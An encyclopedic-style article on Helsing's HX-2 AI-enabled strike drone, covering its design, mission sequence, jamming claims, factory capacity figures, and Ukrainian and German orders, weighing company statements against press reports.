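# Helsing's Resilience Factories and the mass production of HX-2 strike drones

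## The HX-2 drone and the company that makes it

The HX-2 is a 12 kg electric strike drone that the Munich defence company Helsing unveiled in December 2024. It carries a warhead of about 4 kg up to 100 km, uses a camera and onboard artificial intelligence to navigate and find its target, and destroys itself on impact. Helsing makes it in what it calls Resilience Factories, which it wants to build across Europe so that countries can produce drones on their own soil. The first, RF-1, is in southern Germany. When Helsing announced it in February 2025, Airforce Technology reported an initial capacity of more than 1,000 HX-2s a month.

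Helsing's later figures for production and for deliveries to Ukraine are well below the factories' stated capacity of 1,000 drones a month, which is why the factories are disputed. People also disagree about how well the drones work. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a Ukrainian digest of German and American press reports, lists failed launches and missed targets in front-line tests. Helsing (2026) responded by reporting hit rates near 100% in military trials elsewhere.

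Output matters more for the HX-2 than for most weapons because each attack uses up a drone. Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet loitering munitions in the summer of 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026). The German army is about to receive its first strike drones. Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that two German models had passed their trials that November.

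### Between a missile and a piloted drone

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can wait over an area until a target appears and then fly into the target. A missile has a rocket or jet engine and little time to wait in the air, so it usually flies straight to a target chosen before launch. With the small piloted drones common in Ukraine, a pilot steers by live video until impact, so the attack fails if the radio link is lost.

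The HX-2 has a body like a guided missile's, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, but with larger, X-shaped wings and four electric propellers on the tail fins instead of a rocket motor. The wings give it range and time to loiter, and the layout lets it dive steeply. Helsing's benchmark is the Russian Lancet, a weapon of the same class. LostArmour, a pro-Russian group that tracks strikes, had recorded more than 3,400 uses of the Lancet by July 2025, with a monthly peak of 300 in May 2024.

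Published specifications for the HX-2 give the same weight but differ on most other figures. TWZ's *AI-Enabled HX-2 Kamikaze Drones Now In Production For Ukraine* gives a top speed of 220 km/h, citing Helsing, while heise online's *Swarm formation* and Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine* both give 250 km/h and a payload of 4.5 kg. Different versions of the drone cannot explain all of these discrepancies, because reports citing the same executive also differ. After Simon Brünjes, Helsing's vice-president of sales, briefed journalists in Munich in July 2025, Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* reported a speed of "over 200 km/h" and a range of 100 km. Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* cites Brünjes for 250 km/h and 120 km. Helsing's website gives 220 km/h, which seems the safer figure.

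Calibre Defence says the HX-2 reaches its top speed of 220 km/h in the final dive. Ukrinform puts the cruising speed at 80–90 km/h, so the drone would take more than an hour to reach a target 100 km away. Its range in use may also be shorter than advertised. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises a film by the state-owned outlet UNITED24 in which Ukrainian soldiers cited a range of up to 88 km.

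The nose has room for a warhead 310 mm long and 110 mm across. A shaped charge focuses its explosion into a jet of metal, and Calibre Defence estimates that one of roughly that width could pierce about a metre of steel in ideal conditions. That is more than enough to pierce the side or roof of a tank, though explosive reactive armour would considerably reduce the penetration. The soldiers in the UNITED24 film still wanted a larger warhead.

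### From software to drones

Helsing began in March 2021 as a software company that aimed to improve weapons armies already owned. Its founders were Torsten Reil, who had founded a games company; Gundbert Scherf, a former McKinsey partner and defence ministry official; and Niklas Köhler, a machine-learning engineer. Scherf told Ukrinform that the company moved into hardware because customers came to want its software faster than Helsing could fit it into existing systems.

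Helsing chose to make strike drones because of the war in Ukraine. It first helped to automate the reading of satellite radar images there, then looked into correcting artillery fire. Its Ukrainian partners said they had a greater need for strike drones that could reach 40 to 100 km, beyond the range of ordinary artillery, and cope with heavy jamming.

The result was the HF-1, a flying wing built with the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy. According to Rozouvan (2025), in *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine*, Helsing supplied the electronics and AI while Ukrainian industry made the airframe. It is a plain machine with a plywood body, which has the side benefit of letting radar waves through. Militarnyi's *Plywood Drones with AI Capabilities* reported that it could fly for about an hour and cover around 100 km, but soldiers considered 45–50 km a comfortable distance. In the spring of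 2025, crews were still using little of the AI, steering by hand to a known target and switching on the automatic aiming only for the last stretch, where jamming was worst.

German newspapers nicknamed the HX-2 the "mini-Taurus", after the cruise missile that Berlin would not send to Ukraine. Both weapons navigate by landmarks, but Ukrinform calls the label misleading, and it is if taken to mean that the HX-2 is a small cruise missile.

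Helsing built the HX-2 by putting the HF-1's software into its own airframe, which was designed in Germany for mass production and can turn much more sharply. Köhler has said that the company destroyed about 30 drones a week for some two years to bring the HX-2 to maturity, according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. He also said that calibrating such a system takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights. At 30 a week that takes two years or more, so Helsing uses real flights mainly to provide data for a simulator, where it does most of the training.

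Investors have paid for much of this in advance. Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify founder Daniel Ek, led a first round of €100 million in November 2021. Helsing then raised €209 million in 2023, €450 million in 2024 at a valuation of about €5 billion, and €600 million in June 2025 at a valuation of €12 billion. In July 2026 Helsing (2026) announced a further $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. This made it Europe's best-funded defence technology startup, according to Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion*. Scherf compares the approach to drug development, where a company takes the risk before it has a contract. He has also said that Helsing makes no profit on the HX-2s it supplies to Ukraine.

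### One mission, from catapult to target

An HX-2 attack begins when another source spots a target. For example, a reconnaissance drone might spot a tank in a firing position, and the HX-2 then receives a target report with the coordinates and a short description.

The crew then sets up. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew of four that a reporter joined near Pokrovsk. A technician and an electrician fitted the wings and worked the catapult, while a pilot and a navigator sat at laptops in a shelter. They had picked the day for its wind, rain and cloud. The drone has to connect to its ground station before launch, and a connection fault delayed this one. Helsing also offers launch boxes that fit on combat vehicles and eject the drone with compressed air.

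Once airborne, the HX-2 flies itself to the target area. It can navigate without satellites because a camera in its belly films the ground and the onboard computer compares hundreds of terrain features with a stored digital map. Brünjes likened this to a walker who works out where he is by recognising two mountains on a map. The method works only if the camera can see the ground. On the flight DW watched, the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble with navigation and the crew gave up.

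Over the target area, the software searches for the object in the report. Helsing calls this automatic target recognition. The program picks out vehicles and other objects in the camera image, sorts them by type and checks them against context. A related function lets the drone find the same target again after losing sight of it. Brünjes put its accuracy at 99.9%, a company figure, without describing any test.

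Ukrainian crews have probably changed how much they use the HX-2's target recognition. In July 2025, Brünjes said Ukraine would leave it off to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens, Fiorenza reported. A year later, the commander of the Pokrovsk crew, call sign Black, told DW that his crew normally flew to targets reconnaissance pilots had pointed out, but that the HX-2 could identify targets on its own. He added that it could not distinguish wrecked vehicles from intact ones.

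The pilot then looks at the object the software has selected and decides whether to confirm it. Engineers usually say that a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike without approval, and "on the loop" if it acts alone but the person can still step in. On its product page, as quoted by TWZ, Helsing promised a human "in or on the loop", which covers both. The sequence Köhler described is "in the loop" because the pilot must confirm each target, although UAS Vision calls it "on the loop". This requirement is a choice and could change. Brünjes told Ukrinform that the drone could technically carry on and strike without contact, but that Helsing was not giving Ukraine that feature "at this time".

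After confirmation, the drone attacks by itself. Köhler considers the last three seconds the hardest because the HX-2 is diving at high speed towards a target that may be moving, the wind shifts as the drone nears the ground, and there is no time to recover from a mistake. A vehicle crew that notices the drone can also block its view with smoke grenades, and if the vehicle then moves, the HX-2 will miss. Köhler would like later software to let the drone break off and try again, or attack a tank from the angle where its armour is weakest.

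### Altra and the swarm

Altra, Helsing's software for finding and striking targets, connects several weapons, including the HX-2. According to Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, the software merges video and reports from reconnaissance drones and spotters into a single picture of the targets, proposes which weapon should take which one, and lets an operator time several strikes to land together. It handles artillery and mortars as well as drones. Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, explained that it also runs the ground station from which the crew uploads a mission, takes control of a drone or marks a target. For a single HX-2, the main benefit of Altra is therefore a faster strike, since the sighting, the choice of weapon and the launch order all pass through one system.

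It also makes a swarm possible, at least as Helsing uses the word. In its launch statement, Helsing (2024) describes a swarm as a group of HX-2s under one operator, and Ukrinform mentions dozens of them. The crew near Pokrovsk, by contrast, had four people for one drone. In a swarm, Altra draws up the plan and the drones carry it out. Systematic, a Danish software company that works with Helsing on this, cites a more demanding definition, in which the drones communicate and synchronise among themselves during the mission. Helsing's definition is easier to meet, because one person could supervise twenty drones on separate routes without the drones exchanging any data.

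### Jamming, and what still needs a radio link

Electronic warfare works on drones because a receiver picks up the strongest signal. Navigation satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. The drone's video and control links are vulnerable in a similar way, increasingly so as the drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers. Near the target it also drops low, where hills and the curve of the earth may block the signal even without jamming.

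Onboard AI removes the need for those signals. A drone that can navigate by terrain doesn't need satellites, and one that can track a target with its camera doesn't need a pilot during the dive. Helsing claims much more than this. Its launch statement said the HX-2 had "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance", and its website called the drone "immune". The claim of full resistance appeared again when the company announced 6,000 more drones for Ukraine, as reported in Defence Industry Europe's *German defence company Helsing to deliver 6,000 additional HX-2 strike drones*.

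The mission sequence counts against the company's claim that the HX-2 fully resists jamming. The pilot can confirm a target only if the drone can send a picture to the ground and receive an answer. A jammer that cannot disturb the navigation or the dive can still prevent the attack by breaking the link before that exchange. Brünjes said the HX-2 then returns to the last point where it had contact, and the operator decides what to do next. Changing the target in mid-flight also requires the link. Helsing could remove this weakness by letting the drone strike without approval, but that would break its promise of human control.

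Accounts from the front are more modest. Black told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. DraftIDF's summary of the UNITED24 film calls the drone immune to jammers once it has locked on to a target, but attributes some of the failed attacks to extreme loss of signal. This fits a drone that is well protected after lock-on but less so before. Helsing told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to Russian jamming methods, and Brünjes has said that conditions at the front change about every two weeks. A narrower claim would be easier to defend. For instance, the certificate that Helsing says the Ukrainian government gave the HF-1 covers only resistance to GPS jamming.

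The type of link became a selling point in the autumn of 2026. Many Ukrainian drones depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and hartpunkt's *Starlink-Beschränkung zeigt die große Bedeutung von „klassischen“ Datenlinks in der Drohnenkriegsführung* (2026) relayed reports that SpaceX had cut off some of Ukraine's access. The HX-2 has its own radio channel. An unnamed industry source quoted by Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, said that crews valued it for targets near Donetsk that Starlink-guided drones could not reach. The channel does not depend on access to Starlink, but Russian forces can still try to jam it. 24 Канал noted that Helsing has not disclosed the channel's characteristics.

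## How many drones the factories can make and do make

Almost everything published about HX-2 production comes from Helsing's own statements or from factory visits it arranged for journalists. The statements show what the company planned and promised on a given date. Visitors can confirm that people assemble drones at a plant and describe how they work, but they cannot reliably measure a month's output on an escorted tour of a few hours. None of the published figures comes with an outside count.

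### Inside the German plants

Helsing keeps the exact location of RF-1 secret for fear of sabotage or attack. Asia Business Daily's *The 'Nameless Drone Factory'* relays, via the Yonhap news agency, a July 2026 New York Times report on a plant in southern Germany. Production there began in late 2024, which fits RF-1. The plant carries no Helsing sign, and other firms in its business park reportedly do not know that it makes combat drones. The roughly 100 employees have passed identity checks and signed non-disclosure agreements. Many came from German car factories where they faced redundancy.

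If Helsing detects a threat, staff can dismantle the equipment and move it within a day. This is plausible for a plant where people mostly assemble small parts at workbenches, though restarting production elsewhere would presumably take longer.

The French magazine Le Point visited a Helsing plant in March 2026. *Visit to the ultra*, an English version of the article's opening, describes a room with four assembly lines, where about ten workers were putting drones together from parts in numbered baskets. Helsing had two German sites by then, so the plant may not have been RF-1.

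These details allow a rough check on the claimed capacity. A plant making 1,000 drones a month finishes about 48 each working day, or 12 on each of four lines. If 100 employees each work 160 hours a month, that is 16 hours of work per drone, which seems feasible for a 12 kg aircraft with few parts. The ten workers Le Point's reporter described would have only 1.6 hours per drone, so if they were the whole workforce, the plant was probably making far fewer than 1,000 a month. But the reporter was describing one room at one moment, and others may have been working elsewhere in the building or on other shifts.

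Official visitors have not given an independent figure either. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Helsing News & Updates*, a digest of company news, mentions a tour by the NATO commander Admiral Pierre Vandier. It says production at the southern German plant "scales to over 1,000 units monthly", which could mean output or capacity.

### A drone designed for mass production

Helsing says it planned the HX-2 and the factories together, choosing parts, materials and manufacturing methods suited to mass production. According to its web page *Resilience Factories*, "complexity of hardware has been absorbed by software", which greatly reduces the number of components and assembly steps. The drone's terrain navigation is probably an example, since it does work that might otherwise require a jam-resistant satellite receiver or an expensive motion sensor. Helsing can copy software onto every drone at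 almost no cost, whereas workers have to fit and test each extra part on a thousand drones a month. The page gives no parts count, so it is hard to tell how the HX-2 compares with other drones on this point.

Much of the production method comes from the car industry. Michael Schwekutsch, Helsing's vice-president in charge of physical products, previously worked on scaling up production at Tesla. Biggs (2026), in *Helsing's second German Resilience factory is live*, reports that his team uses "digital factory twins", computer models of a plant that let engineers try out a new layout or look for a bottleneck before moving any equipment. The team also works with certification to EN9100, a quality standard for aerospace manufacturers.

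Schwekutsch's staff trace every component. He told Le Point that he could identify which screw went into which drone and which screwdriver a worker used to tighten it. If a batch of parts or a tool turns out to be faulty, Helsing can recall only the affected drones. This is more useful the faster a plant works. At 1,000 drones a month, a fault that goes unnoticed for three months could otherwise make 3,000 drones suspect, many of them already near the front.

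Helsing wants to build the same design in several plants. As Biggs explains, this spreads the risk, because other factories can make up the lost production if one stops. They can do so only if they have spare capacity, however. The plants would also use the same parts, so a shortage of one chip could stop them all at once. Helsing says on its website that each factory will be able to use local suppliers, which would help with some components but probably less with semiconductors.

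An agreement with the German car supplier Schaeffler addresses this weakness. According to Resilience Media's *Helsing turns to automaker Schaeffler to scale drones*, Schaeffler is to make and buy key electronic components and help secure semiconductors and raw materials, while Helsing continues to produce the airframes. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which normally sets out intentions rather than placing an order. Still, it suggests that Helsing expects both the supply of electronics and the number of workbenches to limit production if it does nothing.

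### Capacity, output and deliveries

Helsing (2025) announced 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine when it announced that RF-1 had started work. Odessa Journal reported the capacity figure from that announcement and a promise that the planned European network could scale up to tens of thousands of drones in a conflict. Brünjes gave the next figures at a press briefing in July 2025, reported in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* (Fiorenza, 2025). Helsing gave a delivery rate in January 2026 when it disputed a Bloomberg report that Ukraine was holding off on new orders. Biggs took his production figures for the second German site from a LinkedIn post in February.

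| Date | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More than 1,000 a month | Initial capacity of RF-1 | Odessa Journal |
| July 2025 | 450 a month, expandable to 1,000 | Capacity of RF-1 | Fiorenza |
| July 2025 | 2,500 a month | Capacity with a planned second plant | Fiorenza |
| January 2026 | "Several hundred" a month | Deliveries to Ukraine | Helsing |
| February 2026 | 1,000 a month, expandable to as many as 1,600 | Stated output of the second German site | Biggs |
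| February 2026 | 100,000 a year | Company goal | Biggs |

The February and July 2025 figures for RF-1 contradict each other. Perhaps the building had room to make 1,000 drones a month, but the equipment and staff in place could make only 450. Even then, "initial" was the wrong word for the higher figure, and Helsing's website still uses it. At 1,000 a month, RF-1 could make Ukraine's 6,000 drones in six months, but at 450 it would need more than 13.

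Output in the first half of 2025 may have been below even 450 a month. Janes reported that the HX-2 was still being qualified for Ukraine that July, and that Brünjes expected this to finish within weeks. A manufacturer has good reason not to build thousands of drones that the customer may want changed, so low output in those months would be weak evidence of what the plant could make.

The January 2026 delivery rate is the closest of these figures to a measure of actual output. It leaves out the drones Helsing needs for its own test flights and for trials by other armed forces. But Helsing was defending itself against a report of weak demand, so it had good reason to give the highest figure it could support. A rate of "several hundred" a month, a year after Helsing completed RF-1, fits a plant making around 450 drones a month better than one making 1,000. It could also mean that Ukraine was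 not taking all the drones Helsing could make.

The second German site is probably the plant that Brünjes said in July 2025 was planned. He expected it to raise total capacity to 2,500 drones a month, which implies about 1,500 from the new plant if RF-1 reached 1,000. The site's stated maximum of 1,600 is close to that. The timing also fits, since Schwekutsch said in February 2026 that the facility had not existed six months earlier.

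It is less clear whether this is the plant Helsing calls RF-2. The company's website lists RF-2 as still in planning, with a higher production volume than RF-1. The page is undated and may be old, or Helsing may now use the name for a larger plant it wants to build in Hallbergmoos, near Munich Airport.

The second site's output is also in some doubt. Biggs reports that it was already producing 1,000 drones a month, but Schwekutsch said that Helsing had scaled up "two production sites" and was set up to ship "more than a thousand units per month", which sounds like the capacity of both sites together. If the new plant alone made 1,000 a month, Helsing would normally claim more than that for the two plants. Only four weeks earlier, it had reported deliveries of several hundred.

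German press reports cited by Resilience Media support the same conclusion, putting Helsing's planned output from 2026 at 10,000 to 20,000 drones a year, or roughly 830 to 1,670 a month. Two sites making 1,000 a month each would produce 24,000 a year, which is above that range. RF-1 at 450 a month and the new site at 1,000 would fall within it, so the reports do not rule out Biggs's figure. On balance, Helsing could probably make somewhat more than 1,000 drones a month in Germany by February 2026, and was probably making fewer.

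### Hallbergmoos, Plymouth and Martinsburg

Helsing has announced more plants than it has built, and it has reported HX-2 production only at the two German sites. Hallbergmoos would be the largest known addition in Germany, and its location is public, unlike RF-1's.

Table.Media's *How Helsing stands to benefit from the imminent passage of the Bavarian* (2026) reports that Bavaria's new law for the defence industry was a key factor in Helsing's choice of Hallbergmoos. The local council voted 16 to 6 to start rezoning about 45 hectares, according to Particle News' *Hallbergmoos council opens planning for Helsing drone resilience factory backed by Bavaria*. Helsing has also bought a 25-hectare plot there for possible expansion. It wants a plant that could keep working even if Germany were attacked.

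Antenne Bayern's *Bürger stimmen für Fabrik von Drohnenhersteller Helsing* reports that in July 2026, 59% of voters in Hallbergmoos chose to let the municipality prepare the planning rules for an arms site. The municipality expects construction to begin in 2027 and more than 300 jobs to follow, and Helsing has said it will invest at least €100 million. Particle News reports that the schedule, products and number of staff all depend on future contracts and approvals, so it is too early to count the site towards HX-2 capacity.

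In December 2024, a Helsing spokesperson said the company planned to mass-produce the HX-2 at newly built facilities in Britain as part of a £350 million investment over five years, and spoke of "tens of thousands" of drones a year (Rozouvan, *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*). The British Resilience Factory that opened in Plymouth on 19 November 2025, however, makes the SG-1 Fathom, an autonomous underwater glider that listens for submarines and ships (Rozouvan, 2025, *Helsing to produce SG-1 Fathom underwater glider at UK Resilience Factory*).

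Biggs mentions Plymouth among the factories that could share a single drone design, which is misleading about the site's current work. Helsing's announcement said the 18,000-square-foot site would focus "initially" on maritime products, which leaves room for drones later. The site was still part of Helsing's plans about six months after it opened, when the company said it was "proud to call Plymouth home" in the University of Plymouth's *University and Helsing forge new partnership to drive innovation*. British production of the HX-2 has so far only been announced.

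The American plant is also still at the planning stage. Despite its title, *Helsing opens its first US factory, in West Virginia* (Lunden, 2026) describes a factory that Helsing is going to set up in Martinsburg for $50 million. A week later, *German Drone Manufacturer to Build Factory in West Virginia* (Weber, 2026) still said the company "plans to build" it. In a press release carried by sUAS News as *Helsing Expands U.S. Market, Selecting West Virginia* (2026), Helsing says the plant will make more than 2,000 HX-2s a month "once fully operational" and could expand if demand requires it.

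That would be about 24,000 drones a year, more than the German press reports expected Helsing to make in total in 2026. The $50 million price is modest for that volume, but it is consistent with a plant that assembles light electric drones and needs little heavy machinery. Helsing may have more trouble finding customers than finding the money. The US Army has tested the HX-2 in exercises, but Lunden noted in July 2026 that Helsing had no contract with the US government.

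### The 100,000-a-year goal and a German war stock

Schwekutsch called 100,000 HX-2s a year "what's needed". That is about 8,300 a month, more than eight times RF-1's full capacity of 1,000. If RF-1 reached 1,000 a month, the second German site 1,600 and Martinsburg 2,000, Helsing would make only 4,600 a month, or about 55,000 a year.

The German press reports describe 100,000 drones a year as what Helsing could make in a crisis, not as its normal output. This version of the goal seems more realistic, because in peacetime Helsing would struggle to find buyers for 8,300 strike drones a month and would need a steady supply of batteries, motors and electronics to build them.

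Brünjes's estimate of Germany's needs is larger still. At the July 2025 briefing he said the Bundeswehr would need 120,000 HX-2s to last the 60 days it would take to ramp up production after a war broke out. He recommended holding 200,000, so that 120,000 would be left if an enemy bombarded the depots and destroyed 40% of the stock.

The estimate implies that German forces would use 2,000 HX-2s a day. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the summer of 2026, or a little over 100 a day. Ukraine also uses many other drones, so the comparison does not prove Brünjes wrong. But his job is to sell the HX-2, and Fiorenza's report does not include the assumptions behind his estimate.

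At the rates Helsing has given, building a stock of 120,000 drones would take RF-1 ten years at 1,000 a month. Two German plants making 2,500 a month between them would need four years, and production at 100,000 a year would take more than 14 months. For 200,000 drones, the two plants would need almost seven years.

If German forces still used 2,000 drones a day after the sixtieth day, they would need 60,000 a month, about seven times what Helsing would make at 100,000 a year. Either the army would have to use far fewer drones from then on, or Helsing and other manufacturers would have to expand production well beyond any plan they have announced.

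A large stock would also become outdated as conditions at the front change. Helsing can update the software in a stored drone, but replacing a radio or a camera in 120,000 of them would be slow and expensive. This is a good argument for investing in factories as well as stocks, because a country that can make drones quickly needs to store fewer of them. However, a factory can expand quickly only if it already has trained workers, spare equipment and a reserve of parts, all of which cost money between orders.

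## What Ukraine and Germany have ordered and received

Ukraine and Germany are the HX-2's main customers, and the German government pays for at least part of Ukraine's supply. Most reports give figures of 6,000 drones for Ukraine and 4,300 for Germany. Neither army is known to have received that many, and it is doubtful that either has a firm contract for the full number.

### Two Ukrainian orders

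In 2024 Ukraine ordered 4,000 HF-1s, the plywood drones that Helsing built with Ukrainian industry. Germany pays for them and Ukraine's defence ministry oversees the contract, according to Airforce Technology. In February 2025 Helsing announced that it would produce 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine. It said the earlier 4,000 drones were HF-1s and were still being delivered, according to Euromaidan Press' *Defense tech company Helsing to produce 6,000 additional strike drones for Ukraine* (2025).

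The two orders total 10,000 drones, which DW lists as 4,000 HF-1s and 6,000 HX-2s, but some reports count them all as HX-2s. Censor.NET's *Germany scales up production and supplies Ukraine with drones*, for example, cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express for two orders totalling 10,000 HX-2s. The error may come from Breaking Defense's *Ukraine orders 6,000 loitering munitions from Germany's Helsing* (2025), which cited a Helsing spokesperson as saying that Ukraine had previously ordered 4,000 HX-2s. That contradicts Helsing's own announcement, and the company had unveiled the HX-2 only two months earlier.

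Some of the first 4,000 drones may still be delivered as HX-2s, however. According to Kyiv Post's summary of a January 2026 Bloomberg report, the parties were converting the HF-1 contract to the HX-2. Helsing said the contract had always provided for this switch. About 2,000 HF-1s were still due then, so if Helsing replaced them one for one, Ukraine could receive about 8,000 HX-2s under the two orders.

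### Who is paying for the 6,000

It is unclear whether the 6,000 HX-2s were ever fully funded. Breaking Defense reported that an undisclosed international donor had agreed to pay for them and would announce this itself, but no announcement seems to have followed. In July 2025 Fiorenza reported Scherf as saying that Helsing "wants to supply thousands of HX-2s", which is a strange way to describe an order that was already funded.

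The donor was probably Germany. DW wrote in July 2026 that the German government was funding thousands of HX-2s for Ukraine, though it did not say that the money covered all 6,000. Bloomberg's sources said Berlin would not place a follow-up order until Ukraine showed interest. If Germany had already paid for 6,000 HX-2s, most would still have been undelivered then, and a follow-up order would hardly have been urgent.

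The most likely explanation is that Ukraine placed an order, and a donor promised to fund it but has released the money in stages or only in part. This is an inference, since neither government has published the contract. Counting all 6,000 drones as sold could therefore overstate how busy Helsing's factories are.

### Deliveries and stocks

The delivery figures come from Helsing, press reports and a German aid package described in European Pravda's *Media* (2026). Brünjes gave journalists in Munich the most precise count, which appears in Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine's defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions*.

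| Date | Model | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | HF-1 | 1,950 delivered, 2,050 still due | Odessa Journal |
| November 2025 | HF-1 | About half of the 4,000 delivered, some 40% of those still in stock | Kyiv Post |
| January 2026 | HF-1 | 600 in a German aid package | European Pravda |
| January 2026 | HX-2 | Several hundred a month | Helsing |
| July 2026 | Probably both | "Thousands" since late 2024 | Asia Business Daily |

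HF-1 deliveries seem to have almost stopped in the second half of 2025, because the total delivered by November, "about half" of 4,000, was hardly more than the 1,950 delivered by July. It is unclear whether the 600 in the January package were new. If they were, Ukraine had received roughly 2,600 HF-1s by then, even though the two sides were supposedly switching to the HX-2. Alternatively, Germany may have been reporting drones that had arrived earlier.

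About 800 of the roughly 2,000 drones, or 40 percent, are in storage. Ukraine uses up strike drones quickly, so although any army keeps some weapons in reserve, front-line units would probably have asked for these if they valued them. Kyiv Post reports that Ukrainians had criticised the HF-1 as too expensive and ineffective. The stock is evidence of weak demand for the HF-1, but not much evidence about demand for the HX-2, which had only just reached the front.

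The July 2026 figure of "thousands" comes from the New York Times, relayed by Asia Business Daily, and covers all of Helsing's deliveries since the end of 2024. Helsing was supplying HF-1s at that time, and as late as July 2025 HX-2s were in Ukraine only for qualification. The figure must therefore include both models, and HF-1s alone would account for 2,000 or more.

If Helsing's delivery rate of "several hundred" HX-2s a month means 300 to 500, and the company kept this up from January to June 2026, Ukraine received roughly 1,800 to 3,000 in those six months. An industry source told Rozouvan in October that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, which fits a total in the low thousands. 24 Канал attributes this claim to sources in Ukraine's defence ministry, but the original report does not. The source's phrase "our end-users" sounds more like a supplier's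 than an army's.

### The reported pause and Helsing's reply

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on further Helsing orders. Bloomberg cited five people in Germany and Ukraine and a presentation dated 20 November 2025, which European Pravda says came from a unit under General Gunter Schneider, head of the armed forces department at Germany's defence ministry. The presentation and two of the people linked the weaker demand to problems in front-line tests. Germany, which pays for the drones, decided to wait for renewed interest from Kyiv, so further orders depended on both governments.

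A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Ukraine declined to comment on classified information. The presentation is therefore good evidence of what some German officials believed in November, but it does not prove that either government had formally decided to stop buying.

Helsing responded the same day, saying that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2. It said the unit that had tested the drone wanted more than 1,000 additional ones for combat missions, and that the HX-2 was now listed in an official central ordering system of the Ukrainian army. If true, this is evidence that soldiers are interested in the drone, especially since the largest request came from people who had flown it.

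Helsing's reply and the report of a pause could both be accurate. Units may have been asking for the HX-2 while Kyiv had not yet asked Berlin to pay for more. A unit can ask for 1,000 drones even if no one has the money to buy them, and a listing in an ordering system allows the army to buy drones but does not commit it to doing so. Helsing could also keep delivering drones under its existing contracts during a pause in new ones.

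Demand seems to have grown since then. Rozouvan's source said in October 2026 that more units near the Russian border wanted the HX-2 because it does not rely on Starlink. But 24 Канал noted that Defense Express found the claims hard to check independently, and that Ukraine needs thousands of medium-range drones, which European industry has yet to prove it can supply. No new Ukrainian contract appears to have followed, so the pause in orders may never have ended.

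### Germany's test purchase and framework contracts

Germany started by ordering loitering munitions for extended testing by the troops, according to Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*. The defence ministry confirmed two contracts in April 2025, and a spokesperson said it was buying "a large number" from each maker but gave no figure. Fiorenza reported that the Bundeswehr planned to use the test results to decide whether to buy more or look for other suppliers. Helsing confirmed in July that the HX-2 was one of the models.

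The ministry then prepared a much larger purchase. *Germany awards Stark and Helsing contracts to deliver next-generation strike drones* (Page, 2026) described procurement documents obtained by the Financial Times, in which the number of drones was blacked out. Helsing and Stark Defence, a Berlin startup, were each to receive an initial contract worth €269 million. Options could raise the total to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark.

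On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the initial contracts but cut back the options. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the two contracts at about €270 million each, for 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 of Stark's Virtus, a larger drone that takes off vertically. Defense News gives €268 million each. The drone numbers are less certain because the ministry has not published them.

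The committee limited each company to €1 billion. DroneXL, citing Reuters, reports that the lawmakers feared "billions in de facto budget commitments" without parliamentary control. The cap cut Helsing's possible total by about a third and Stark's by almost two-thirds.

Sources disagree about when the ministry must return to parliament. Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that purchases beyond €1 billion need new approval, as does DroneXL. Großwald reports that every further order needs it, and Defense News likewise reports that additional purchases need lawmakers' consent. In either case, Helsing can count on only about the first €270 million without further decisions in Berlin.

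Germany added a third supplier in April, when the budget committee approved a purchase of Rheinmetall's FV-014, Janes reported. The ministry wants three makers because one might fail to reach series production and because drones with different abilities give commanders more choice, according to DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*. Helsing therefore has to compete for later orders even though it already has a contract. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat on the committee, told Defense News that lawmakers could steer future money to the most capable drones.

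### Why the first firm orders covered only test munitions

A framework contract sets the terms on which the army may buy, and the army then places separate orders, known as call-offs. osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering "Kamikaze" Drones* reports that Germany agreed to buy a fixed first quantity, subject to qualification, but does not have to buy the optional quantity.

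BAAINBw, the Bundeswehr's procurement office, first orders enough drones for the qualification tests. In these, the maker has to prove that its drone is safe and works as specified, including with a live warhead. If the drone passes, the office can order series-produced drones for the troops. If it fails, cancellation clauses let the government withdraw from the contract.

Nine months after the vote, Germany had still not placed a firm order for the 4,300 HX-2s. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that firm orders covered only munitions for qualification, because the Bundestag had allowed the purchase of series drones only after they passed. The HX-2 had completed the live-warhead phase in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2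 erfolgreich ab* (2026), but that was only one part of qualification.

The condition protects the state from paying for thousands of drones that do not work. It matters more here than in an ordinary purchase because Germany is testing the drones and training soldiers in parallel to save time. DroneXL reports that the Bundeswehr has had both models modified, so experience with the Ukrainian version cannot fully replace German tests. Helsing, however, must keep its factories ready for an order that depends on a test result.

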